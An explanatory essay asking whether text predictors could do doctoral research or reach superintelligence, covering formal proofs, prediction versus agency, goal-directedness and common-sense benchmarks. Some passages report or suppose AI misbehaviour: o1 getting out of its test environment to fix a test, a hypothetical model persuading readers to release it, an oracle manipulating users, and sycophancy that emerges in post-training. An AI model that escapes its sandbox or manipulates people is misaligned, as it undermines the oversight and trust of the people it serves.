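A reader or a program can check a mathematical proof without experiments, fieldwork or a long wait for results, because the whole argument is on the page. The problem is usually stated precisely, so it is also clear when the system has solved it. In most other subjects, a PhD candidate has to argue that the question was the right one and that the evidence answers it. AI agents have struggled in those subjects to choose good questions and design convincing studies.

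Easy checking also makes a model useful even if it usually fails. A model that solves only one problem in eleven can still produce many results if someone can tell which proofs are correct. Lean can do this for any proof written in formal code, provided that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. It also removes much of the risk of small errors accumulating over a long argument, because it rejects a proof with even one invalid step. Developers can also use these checks as verifiable rewards in training.

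Until recently, putting a proof into formal code took so long that few mathematicians did it. In September Anthropic announced that a swarm of agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by 9 November the company could do the same in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems" but warn that rushing to formalise the whole subject would probably do lasting damage.

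In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026), Marcus writes that OpenAI's system could be a real step towards general intelligence, or just a clever use of Lean and machine-generated training data that would not work in other fields. He complains that OpenAI revealed almost nothing about the system's training or procedure, which makes the two possibilities hard to tell apart. The problems are varied, which counts against the narrowest version of the second explanation, but they are all in mathematics.

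The same secrecy limits what the results can show about text prediction. GPT models begin as text predictors, and if OpenAI built this one the same way, a system that started by predicting text has produced enough results for many doctorates. But it also had a great deal of other training, which evidently matters. Xiaolei Wu told Proofs and Prompts of trying many times, without success, to get ChatGPT to settle a famous question about an object called Thompson's group F, which the unreleased model did settle. Wu guesses that the unreleased model succeeded because it was newer or used more tokens, and ChatGPT is also far more than a text predictor.

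A fairer test of prediction would be to give the base model the same 4,000 problems, with as many attempts as the budget allowed, and check each attempt with Lean. OpenAI's announcement includes no such comparison.

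## Whether prediction becomes agency, and whether agency is needed

A mathematical proof needs no laboratory, so a system could produce one just by answering a question. Most other research requires somebody to try things, see what happens and decide what to try next. A text predictor doesn't do this by itself. People disagree about whether a good enough predictor would start doing so, and whether it would need to in order to write a thesis or count as superintelligent.

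### Predicting and choosing

A predictor gives a probability for each thing that might come next. An agent uses such probabilities to choose what to do. In the standard theory, it takes the action with the highest expected value:

expected value of an action = Σ (probability of an outcome, given the action) × (value of that outcome)

The Σ means a sum over all possible outcomes. The formula contains a prediction, but it also needs a list of actions and a measure of how good each outcome is, and a predictor has neither.

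Mathematicians have described an ideal version of each. The ideal predictor is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. It considers every computer program whose output begins with the data so far, x, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q whose output begins with x

Here ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits. The chance that the next digit is 0 is the share of the total weight that belongs to programs that output 0 next. Suppose the data are 0101010101 and only two programs fit. One is 10 bits long and alternates forever, while the other is 15 bits long and outputs only 1s after the tenth digit. The shorter program has 32 times the weight, so the next digit has a 97% chance of being 0.

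No computer can carry out this method in full, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell what each will do. But Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) report in *From AGI to ASI* that it makes the fewest mistakes of any predictor, averaged over all the worlds a program could describe. They suggest that training a large model to predict internet text roughly approximates this method.

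The ideal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter built on Solomonoff's predictor. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the whole agent in one line, here without its subscripts:

next action = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum uses Solomonoff's weighting again, but each program q now represents a possible world that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The bracket adds the rewards from the present step, k, to the end of the agent's life, m. Each max picks the best action at a future step, and each Σ before the bracket averages over how the world might respond. The arg max returns the first action of the best plan.

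*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes this as extending prediction from a passive observer to an active agent. This changes what has to be predicted. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) uses the probability of each observation given the agent's chosen actions. That probability can differ from how often the observation follows those actions in a set of records. If doctors give a strong drug only to their sickest patients, the records will show many deaths after the drug, even if it saves lives. A model that predicts medical notes accurately could therefore still give bad advice about the drug.

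Genewein and colleagues cite work suggesting that the predictor could, in principle, do most of what AIXI does. Adding explicit planning would then turn it into a general agent. They leave open how far today's harnesses and reinforcement learning do this. Planning is a small part of AIXI's formula, but it can require a lot of computation. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ plans of 20 steps, even before counting the world's responses.

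### Two experiments and a short loop

Suppose a chemist has two theories about a reaction, A and B, and considers them equally likely. Experiment 1 gives a positive result 80% of the time if A is true and 60% if B is true. Experiment 2 gives a positive result 90% of the time if A is true and 10% if B is true. A predictor given this information can calculate that the chance of a positive result is 70% for experiment 1 and 50% for experiment 2 without either experiment being run.

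A short program added to the predictor can use its probabilities to calculate how often each experiment would lead the chemist to the right theory, which is 60% of the time for experiment 1 and 90% for experiment 2. The program has a laboratory robot run experiment 2, adds the result to the predictor's text and runs the predictor again. A positive result raises the probability of A from 50% to 90%, and a second one raises it to about 99%. The program stops when the probability of either theory passes 95%.

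The combined system is now an agent, because it chooses actions to bring about an outcome and adjusts to what happens. It is a very limited one, with two possible experiments and a single fixed aim. The predictor hasn't changed, so all of the system's agency comes from a few lines of ordinary code and a robot.

### Portraying an agent

Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, argued in 2022 that a text predictor can portray agents without being an agent, and calls such a model a simulator. Astral Codex Ten explains the idea by comparing GPT to the laws of physics, which determine how events play out as GPT determines how a text plays out. The laws of physics apply to a woman looking for her keys, but they have no goal themselves.

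*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a short story, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. In the model's continuation, David gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to keep track of two characters' conflicting aims, and there is no reason to think it shares either.

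If a harness carries out the commands that a fictional hacker types, the damage is real whether or not the underlying network has any goals. Janus accepts that a portrayed agent can have real effects. But the distinction between having goals and portraying an agent that has them still matters in practice, because it affects how long an aim lasts. A portrayed agent can disappear when the scene changes, and the same model will portray its opponent just as readily. This would be a problem in a three-year research project, where a base model might have its fictional scientist give up after the first failed experiment because that was a likely next event in the story.

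### Steering in order to predict

The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It* argues that training a model only to predict would probably lead it to steer toward outcomes eventually. To predict a complicated world, the model would need internal parts that direct its attention to what matters. The best way to predict something is also often to act, as when a scientist designs and runs an experiment. The website also argues that such a model would probably end up pursuing strange aims of its own.

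The training text has already been written, so nothing the model outputs can change the next token, and acting on the world can never lower the loss. Training can reward a model for directing its own attention, but that is very different from directing events. A chess program, for example, concentrates its search on promising moves but does not choose them for their effects beyond the board.

A defender of the site's view could reply that training only needs to produce a general ability to plan, which might then be used for other things. To predict what a skilled general will do next, a model needs something that can plan a campaign. Predictions can also affect the world once people read them. A published election forecast, for example, may change how people vote. If developers keep whichever models turn out to be right, they may favour models that make self-fulfilling forecasts. Prediction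 could lead to steering in this way, but that depends on how people select and use the models, not on next-token training alone. According to the site, the question is moot because developers now also train models to complete tasks.

### Goals before and after further training

No study covered here directly tests whether a base model pursues goals of its own, but some recent work provides indirect evidence. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic propose that a base model learns to portray many characters and that later training mostly refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. Anthropic describes the Assistant before that later training as "pure roleplay".

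Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a trained model's agency comes from the Assistant. On one view, all of it does, and the network is like an operating system that runs the character. On the opposite view, the network has alien goals and plays the Assistant only when that serves them. They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which a model rewarded for keeping users engaged learns to switch to whichever character holds a user's interest. The whole system would then pursue engagement, although none of its characters had that aim.

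Through reinforcement learning, networks that started from random numbers have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human games. This is one good reason to think that reinforcement learning can create agency without a character to portray. But language models start from a predictor that can already portray characters, so the same training might only make an existing character more effective. Marks and colleagues say that the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

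*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares how well base models and their post-trained versions match human behaviour. The base model matched it better in almost every direct comparison, although the average differences were small. In the Qwen family, the gap widened with each generation. One would expect this if base models reproduce the variety of people in their training text and post-training moves them away from it. However, a model can become less like people without acquiring goals.

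*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) examines how models give in to the user, a behaviour that looks more like an aim. In five families of open models, the base models already treated a claim in the text as evidence and weighted it by who made it. Later training made the models firmer, but it also made them abandon a stated answer when the user objected. How often they did so was unrelated to how firmly they held the answer. So the behaviour that looks most like trying to please somebody came from the later training.

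Even trained models do not always pursue the goals they are given very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated a model's ability from how fully it uses that ability:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring the blocks with an unreliable ruler. Suppose random choices give an average height of 15 cm, the model should average 18 cm given how well it measures, and it averages 17 cm. It has gained 2 of the possible 3 cm over random choice, so its score is 2/3. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the measuring skill it has.

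Everitt and colleagues tested eight commercial models and found that most scored below 1 on at least some tasks, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. Encouraging prompts helped only a little. These models date from early 2025 or before, and agents have become much more persistent since then. All eight had also had later training, so the results don't show how a base model would do. To find out, one could write the same task as a dialogue, have a base model continue it, and compare its score with that of the version that had later training.

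The examples of initiative in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another page on Yudkowsky and Soares's site, also come from models given further training after pretraining. In one, OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Overall, the evidence fits the view that base models mostly portray agents and that task training makes them act more like agents themselves, but it is too indirect to rule out goals in a much stronger predictor.

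### Acting in order to learn

Gwern, who wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis*, thinks a system that can't act will also be less intelligent. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* takes its idea of a tool from Holden Karnofsky, who compared tool AI to Google Maps. Tools and agents both work out the best action, but a tool only displays it, while an agent carries it out.

Gwern argues that a system learns faster if it can choose what to observe. Suppose a material melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test shows only whether it has melted at one temperature. Testing at 500 degrees rules out half the range, and the next test can rule out half of what is left. Ten tests are enough to find the melting point to within a degree. Testing at random temperatures would take about a thousand tests or more.

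The essay also discusses AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which first learned to predict human players' moves. It then became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that never appeared in the human games. Records of expert games have large gaps because experts avoid terrible moves, so a predictor trained on those records may play badly after one.

Gwern argues that agents are almost automatically at least as intelligent as tools, because an agent can always choose to just answer. But an agent still has to learn when just answering is best, and this takes data that a predictor could have used to improve its predictions. Even for AIXI, Hutter reported only weak results on whether it would predict optimally when rewarded for correct predictions.

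Others object that predicting a huge collection of existing text is still the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence. On this view, an agent would rely on a large predictor for most of its thinking, just as AlphaGo started from human games. Gwern agrees that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much acting adds to a good predictor. The melting-point example shows that acting can add a great deal, but also that choosing what to do can be simple enough for a person or a short program, without the predictor needing any goals.

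### A researcher that only writes

In 2020, soon after GPT-3 appeared, a LessWrong contributor asked what could go wrong if people had "GPT-N", an imagined successor, write a post for the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The example was a post about how to inspect machine-learning models. The contributor assumed that GPT-N could write as well as a team of experts, so asking it for posts would be a way to automate the research.

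Many of the dangers people suggested involve GPT-N's influence on its readers. It might argue convincingly for a false conclusion, or researchers might slowly drift towards ideas to which it assigned high probability. One person worried that GPT-N might contain a hidden planner that would choose arguments to persuade people to release it. Another thought it wouldn't scheme, because it had no concept of affecting its environment. One reply, which seems to be a language model's attempt at the post, announced a series on auditing the thinking of complex models, then digressed into definitions of artificial intelligence.

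Asking whether a text predictor could write a PhD thesis assumes that research can be produced entirely as text. This has turned out to be closest to true in mathematics. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 could also run hundreds of experiments, but experts still rejected the agents' papers, so the ability to act did not make up for poor judgement about what to test.

### Science without goals

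*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system, "Scientist AI", that would do science without being an agent. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Unlike GPT, the system would be built to explain what people write rather than to imitate it, so it could give the probability that a claim is true. A text predictor instead gives the probability that somebody would write the claim, so its output can leave out knowledge it has.

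The proposal also includes safeguards against steering. The system's training objective would not depend on how its answers affected the world. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, it could predict what would happen in an imagined world where it did not exist or had no influence. Bengio and colleagues also expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because this would bring it closer to the single correct solution to its training problem.

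Bengio and colleagues argue that such a system could design experiments, since its probabilities show which result would be most informative. The chemist's example uses the same calculation. But they concede that someone could turn the system into an agent by putting it in a loop, asking it how to achieve a goal and continuously feeding it the results of each action.

They treat this as misuse, to be prevented with technical safeguards, security and law. They also regard agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals and what it can do. A loop that chooses between two experiments has very little agency. Their approach is reasonable for a careful laboratory, but it doesn't remove the incentive to give the loop more to do. The 2025 paper is also a research plan, so it can't show that such a system would be as good at science as the agents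 it is meant to replace.

### Which parts of a thesis require action

A system that only answers questions could do much of the work in a thesis. It could propose a research question, summarise papers it has been given, design a study, interpret the results and write the chapters. A thesis based on a proof, or on an idea like Don Swanson's about fish oil, may need nothing more. For other kinds of thesis, a pure predictor could still write the text if a student did the laboratory work or the interviews, although the student would then have done much of the research.

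Somebody also has to go back to the predictor when results come in. Ten experiments with two possible results each can turn out in 1,024 ways, and a real project has far more surprises than that, so a single plan for every eventuality is possible only in theory. If the student reports each result and asks what to do next, the predictor has to give only ten answers. The student provides the feedback loop, and together the student and the predictor adjust the project as the QAA requires.

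### A superintelligence made of answers

Whether a machine that only answers questions could be a superintelligence depends partly on the definition. Bostrom's definition doesn't require goals, so a machine that gave better answers than any expert on nearly every subject could meet it. Hutter defines intelligence as an agent's ability to do well in a wide range of environments. On that definition, an answering machine counts as intelligent only to the extent that its answers are actions that help it succeed. The proof that capable agents contain world models doesn't settle which definition to use, because it assumes an agent and doesn't show whether a good world model has to belong to one.

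Bostrom calls such a machine an oracle. According to the essay on tool AIs, he warns that an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, and that even a safe one would give its owner enormous power to misuse. A person who checks every answer could catch some problems, but would probably check less carefully as the answers kept being right.

*Tools want to become agents* raises the stranger difficulty that a very capable tool might recommend turning itself into an agent. Suppose someone asks it for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources, and it may be better at the work than anyone else, so the best plan may be to let it do the job as an agent. The tool could recommend this without any desire for freedom, simply because it is the best plan.

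The owner can refuse and ask for a plan that people can carry out, but that plan may be much slower. Gwern points out that if a human supervisor accounts for half the time a process takes, speeding up the machine can at most double the speed of the whole process. That would be a crippling disadvantage in high-frequency trading, but an hour spent approving the next experiment would hardly matter in a biology project where the cells take two weeks to grow.

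## Whether better common sense alone would be enough

One reason to have a person approve each step is that a machine may do something no sensible adult would do. Common sense is the everyday knowledge and inference about objects, people and situations that nearly all adults share. We use it to infer that a cup will slide off a tilting tray, or that a guest who keeps looking at the clock probably wants to go home. For decades many AI researchers thought that a lack of common sense was the main obstacle to general intelligence. If they were right, a machine that had common sense and could do everything computers already do well might be superintelligent.

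### From McCarthy's airport to the Winograd schemas

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, took up the problem in *Programs with Common Sense* (1959). He wanted a program that would work out the obvious consequences of what it knew. In his example, a man at his desk needs to get to the airport. From a few facts about desks, cars and roads, the program should conclude that the man should walk to his car and drive. But every such fact has exceptions. The car may be out of fuel or the road may be closed, and nobody can list everything that might go wrong.

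In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project in which people entered everyday knowledge by hand in a logical language. He hoped Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. Nearly four decades later it had tens of millions of entries, but it still could not learn from ordinary text the way he had hoped.

In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test of common sense using pairs of sentences called Winograd schemas. One pair begins with "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." A reader knows that "it" means the trophy, and that if "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a program has to know something about containers. The best program in a 2016 contest got 58% right. Four years later GPT-3 got about 88% on a standard set without any training for the task,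 although some of the schemas were in its training text. GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to predict text, so this is rare direct evidence of how much common sense a model can get from prediction alone.

Researchers called understanding language an "AI-complete" problem, meaning that solving it would solve everything else in AI too. The term comes from computer science, where a fast method for any "NP-complete" problem would give a fast method for all the others. Language seemed to be AI-complete because any subject can come up in a conversation. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that anyone who built a machine that understood language as well as an adult would probably also have built one that could do everything else human intelligence can, or be close to doing so.

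Computer scientists can prove that NP-complete problems convert into one another, but nobody has a comparable proof that other problems of intelligence convert into language problems. Some of AI's founders made a similar claim about chess in the 1950s. They expected a successful chess program to capture the core of human thought, but chess programs turned out to need very little of it.

### Whether size would remove the blunders

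GPT-3 did well on the schemas but still made absurd mistakes. In 2020 Marcus and Davis gave it a story in which someone at a party has no spoon and stirs lemonade with a cigarette, which turns out to be a bad idea. In GPT-3's continuation, something fell on the floor and someone founded a cremation association. Marcus thought GPT-3 made such mistakes because it lacked a stable picture of the situation, and that making the model bigger would not give it one.

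Scott Alexander disagreed in a June 2022 post called *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*. GPT-3 could already answer many of the questions that GPT-2 had gotten wrong, and he expected later models to answer the ones GPT-3 got wrong. Marcus replied that new failures kept turning up, and that getting the old questions right did not show understanding.

A commenter on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, wrote that GPT-3 couldn't describe what happens when you stir a drink with a cigarette, because nobody had ever written about doing that. Someone replied with a GPT-3 continuation in which the ash made the lemonade more bitter and the narrator poured it away.

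GPT-3 did worse on another question, in which Janet wants to buy Jack a top and Penny tells her not to because he already has one. A person might continue the story by saying that Jack will make her take it back, but GPT-3 wrote that he would like a bottom. When an Astral Codex Ten reader added that the top was a toy, GPT-3 gave the same answer. Its explanation was that the top was a piece of clothing, so Jack needed something like trousers or a skirt.

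Language models' scores on SimpleBench, a test of common sense, have risen sharply since 2024. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes 213 multiple-choice questions, some of them trick questions, that require an understanding of space, time or social cues. Each has six options, so guessing would score about 17%. On an older SimpleBench leaderboard, GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, scored 17.8%, and Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, scored 76.4%. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a software company's copy of the scores from 8 September, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%, though Tabbit could not recheck the figures.

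*Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports that people score 83.7% on SimpleBench, based on only nine people who answered 25 questions each. Even if all 225 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 points either way, so the best models are about level with people rather than clearly ahead.

Alexander was therefore mostly right that the blunders would go away, at least in text. Scale and later training both seem to have helped. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI made mainly by scaling up prediction, scored 34.5%, about twice GPT-4o's score. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 have the same base model, but R1 had much more reinforcement learning on reasoning, and it scored 30.9% against 18.9% for the original V3. None of these scores comes from a pure text predictor.

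### Everyday reasoning in late 2026

SimpleBench has little room left to separate the best models, so researchers have looked for other simple questions that models get wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 of them, about 58% with a picture. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture are not steaming. The questions come in families of four that require the same skill, and the team kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed.

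GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single attempt. People got 90.8%, but they answered only one question from each family and had no calculator. The team also counted the families in which a model answered all four questions correctly on each of four attempts, 16 answers in all. GPT-6.2 Astra did this for 92.4% of families. Claude Opus 5.5 did it for only 63.0%, although it got 91.2% on single attempts.

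If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, it would have got all 16 right only about 70% of the time. It did better because most of its errors are on a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. Giving it four attempts at each question, and counting a question as solved if any attempt was right, raised its score by only 0.1 points.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of whether a system can handle an unfamiliar situation. The player gets a simple turn-based game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The games avoid language and outside knowledge and assume only very basic ideas, such as what an object is. People can solve all of them. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out.

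GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In one set of runs it needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. But the score depends heavily on the harness. The model's best result was 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up, where it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The 99.9% score came from a harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize does not call this general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

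Models do much worse when they have to understand a photograph or a video. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) asks 522 questions about what a scene implies, such as whether a car would fit between two others or why a man has stopped running after a bus. Twenty people got 93.1% right, while GPT-6 Astra got 53.6%. On physical and spatial questions, people scored 94.9% and Astra again scored 53.6%. On social questions, people scored 89.1% and Astra 46.1%. Scale Labs now lists Gemini 4 Argon first, at 55.4%, which is within the margin of error of Astra's score.

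### Two more books on a shelf

One of these questions shows an angled photograph of a long library shelf of bound law journals and asks whether two more white books would fit. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives the answer as yes, because they would fit in the existing gaps. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered three times, and every answer was that there wasn't enough space.

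The correct answer requires noticing the gaps, comparing them with the width of a book despite the slanted view, and ignoring how full the shelf looks. Any of the three models could explain that a book fits into a gap wider than itself, but they failed to apply this to the shelf. Guo and colleagues found the same weakness more widely, with 62% of failures on questions about what is physically feasible coming from misjudging size or fit.

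Across the whole test, they attributed 53% of failures to misreading something visible, 41% to missing something the scene implied, and only 5% to reasoning badly about facts the model had got right. So the low scores are partly due to poor vision, and a model with better vision might do much better without learning anything new about books or people. Elorian, which made the test with Scale AI, picked this question because the models failed it, so it doesn't show how often models make such mistakes.

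A pure text predictor couldn't attempt the question unless somebody described the shelf to it, and a description that mentioned two gaps as wide as a book would give away most of the answer. Text tests can make a model's common sense look better than it is, partly because whoever writes the question has already decided what matters in the scene.

### The argument that common sense would suffice

Two books each contain part of an argument that common sense would be enough. In *The Technological Singularity* (2015), Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, discusses what machines lack and how a machine with human-level intelligence could lead to superintelligence. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the advantages such a machine would have over a brain.

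The argument starts from the claim that common sense is the last human ability machines lack. A machine that gained it could then do everything a person can, and would have advantages no person has. Bostrom points out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs through about two billion cycles. This doesn't mean that a machine would think ten million times as fast, but a thousand copies, each working only ten times as fast as a person, would do 10,000 years of work in a year. The copies could also perfectly recall every paper in their field, and their owner would have to train only one of them before copying it.

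The later steps are fairly strong, because Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes a mind that does what ours does but much faster. The weak point is the claim that common sense is the last missing ability. Suppose research takes ten abilities and a machine has eight. Adding common sense makes nine. A thousand copies of that machine would all lack the tenth, and making them faster would only get them stuck sooner.

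Neither book claims that common sense is the only thing missing. Shanahan says machines would also need creativity. Bostrom argues that a machine that understood language as fully as a human does would probably have the other abilities already. In that case, common sense would be a sign of general intelligence rather than its cause, and adding it alone would not produce the other abilities.

### Whether it is the last thing missing

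The most obvious objection is that nearly every adult has common sense and none is superintelligent. This shows that superintelligence takes more than common sense, but it doesn't refute the argument above, which adds common sense to a machine that already outdoes people in other ways. No person has had common sense along with perfect recall and a thousand copies of themselves, so the human example doesn't show what that combination could do.

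A better objection is that being good at one thing is a much weaker sign of being good at another in machines than in people. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but the same model gets barely half of the *Sixth Sense* questions right. Kelly and colleagues found that models tend to do best on the kinds of simple question that people find hardest. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always get right, while models had trouble counting objects, which people find easy. If a model can be this good at mathematics and still have poor common sense, a model could also gain common sense without getting better at anything else.

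For the same reason, passing a test of common sense is weaker evidence about a model than about a person. An opinion article from the University of Sydney (2026) makes this point about professional exams. A student who does well on the bar exam will probably make a competent lawyer, because in people the understanding needed to pass carries over to the job, but we can't assume this of a language model. Likewise, an adult who scores 84% on SimpleBench also knows how to behave at a funeral, but a model's 84% is mainly evidence of how well it answers similar questions.

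Research also requires some things that common sense doesn't include. A researcher can use common sense to rule out a silly question, but not to predict which sensible questions will produce useful results. A sensible adult also needs years of study to learn organic chemistry. ARC-AGI-3 does measure learning, and Astra's result on it is impressive, but learning the rules of a small game involves far less than learning a science.

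Recent models provide a partial test of the argument. Their everyday reasoning in text is now about as good as an adult's. Yet when Fujimura had GPT-6.1 choose its own research questions, AI reviewers gave the resulting papers low marks for novelty. If common sense had been the last obstacle, such models would probably produce much better research, at least in subjects that don't require looking at anything.

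A defender of the argument could answer that the models' common sense is still incomplete, as the picture tests show, so nobody has yet tested whether full common sense would be enough. That is fair, but counting every failure as a lack of common sense would stretch the term. When one of the agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues cut its exploration short, a supervisor might well have said that it had no sense. If the term covers research judgement as well, common sense may indeed be the last thing missing, but only because it then includes most of what makes a good researcher, and not just what nearly every adult has.

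### Davis's criticism of Bostrom

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University and one of the people behind the Winograd test, has a more general objection to arguments of this kind. Bostrom describes how fast a machine's intelligence might grow with a simple formula:

rate of growth in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is how strongly the machine resists improvement. If effort doubles and resistance stays the same, intelligence grows twice as fast. In *Ethical Guidelines for a Superintelligence* (2015), his review of Bostrom's book, Davis objects that this account treats intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. He also doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Brains grew a great deal before humans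 evolved, without giving any animal power like ours, and elephants do not dominate mice.

The test scores of 2026 support the first of these points. It is hard to give one number for the intelligence of a model that is far better than nearly everyone at mathematics and far worse than nearly everyone at reading a scene. This means "human level" is not a point on a scale that a machine could reach by gaining one more ability. Bostrom's argument about speed and copying could still hold, because it requires only a machine that is at least as good as a person at each thing separately. But to meet that requirement, a machine would have to match people everywhere it now falls short, not only in common sense.

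### Common sense and long unsupervised work

A more modest case for common sense is that machines can't make full use of their other abilities without it. Nobody can leave a brilliant mathematician alone with a laboratory budget if the mathematician has a small chance each day of making an absurd decision. Several failures of AI research agents were like this, including the comparison with a broken standard method in Trehan and Chopra's trial and the forbidden training schedule that Amazon's agents kept trying. Avoiding these mistakes takes very little expertise. Kelly and colleagues also note that a single basic mistake can ruin a task with many steps.

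LeCun's formula for how errors add up gives a rough estimate of the effect. If a project required 100 separate judgements as difficult as the team's questions, a system that got 97.8% of them right would complete it without a mistake 11% of the time. The real figure should be higher, because the team chose questions that models had failed.

But the same calculation for people, at 90.8%, gives less than one chance in 10,000, and people still finish long projects because they correct their mistakes as they go. So a machine needs to find its mistakes, but it may not need to make fewer of them than GPT-6.2 Astra already does. Asking it the same question again doesn't help much when it gives the same wrong answer nearly every time.

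Acting on the answer can help reveal a mistake. A robot that tried to put the two books on the shelf would soon discover that they fit. Research often gives no such clear signal, since a comparison with a badly broken method still produces a neat table of results, and somebody has to recognize that those results are implausible.

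## What else superintelligence is thought to require

Researchers draw on experience as well as common sense to spot implausible results, and lasting experience is one of several things people say machines still lack. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its mental abilities. It scores models out of 100, with 10 points for each of ten areas taken from a psychological theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57. The mathematics score rose from 4 points to the full 10, but both models got zero for storing long-term memories.

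Models have changed a lot since then. GPT-6 Astra would probably gain points for reasoning about new problems, given its success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but it has trouble with photographs and would probably still lose points for vision. The total alone is a poor measure of ability, because a model with full marks in nine areas and none for memory storage would score 90 and still remember nothing from yesterday's work. Even a score of 100 would only mean matching an educated adult, which is far short of superintelligence.

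### Learning that lasts

In a June 2025 essay, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel gave the lack of continual learning as his main reason for doubting that AGI was close. He compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of beginners. Each student plays once, makes a mistake and leaves, and the teacher writes down what went wrong for the next student to read. Nobody learns to play that way, however good the notes are. Richard Sutton goes further, and thinks a system able to learn on the job would make today's separate training phase unnecessary.

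A model could keep learning on the job if developers kept training it on whatever it encounters, but this tends to damage what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and predicts w times its input. One task needs w = 2 and a later task needs w = 3. Training on the later task alone moves w to 3, which makes every answer to the first task 50% too high. A large network can learn both tasks, but each training step lowers only the loss on the examples in that step, so training on new material can still damage old skills. Developers therefore mix old material with new, which makes every lasting update a sizeable training run.

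Notes and long inputs can replace some of this learning. Current models can take in about a million tokens at most. A doctoral student who read five papers a week, at 10,000 tokens each, would reach that limit in 20 weeks and read 7.8 million tokens in three years. Notes can be much shorter than the papers, but a model doesn't always act on them. Amazon's agents, for example, kept trying a training schedule that their instructions had ruled out.

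METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives a practical reason to think this matters. It compares models with skilled people who are new to the project, and warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that these people are closer to new hires or freelancers than to experienced staff. A model that matches a new employee may be well behind that employee six months later.

Copying a model could partly get around the problem. If a thousand copies each spent a month in a different laboratory, their owner could train the next version on a thousand months of records. The model would still learn only between versions, but from far more experience than any person gets. This works only if training can extract a lesson that appears just once or twice in the records.

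### Learning from few examples

Current training needs many examples. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on limited text, allows 100 million words (about 130 million tokens), roughly what a child has heard by the age of 13. GPT-3 trained on about 2,300 times as much, and Instella-MoE trained on 7.1 trillion tokens, about 55,000 times as much.

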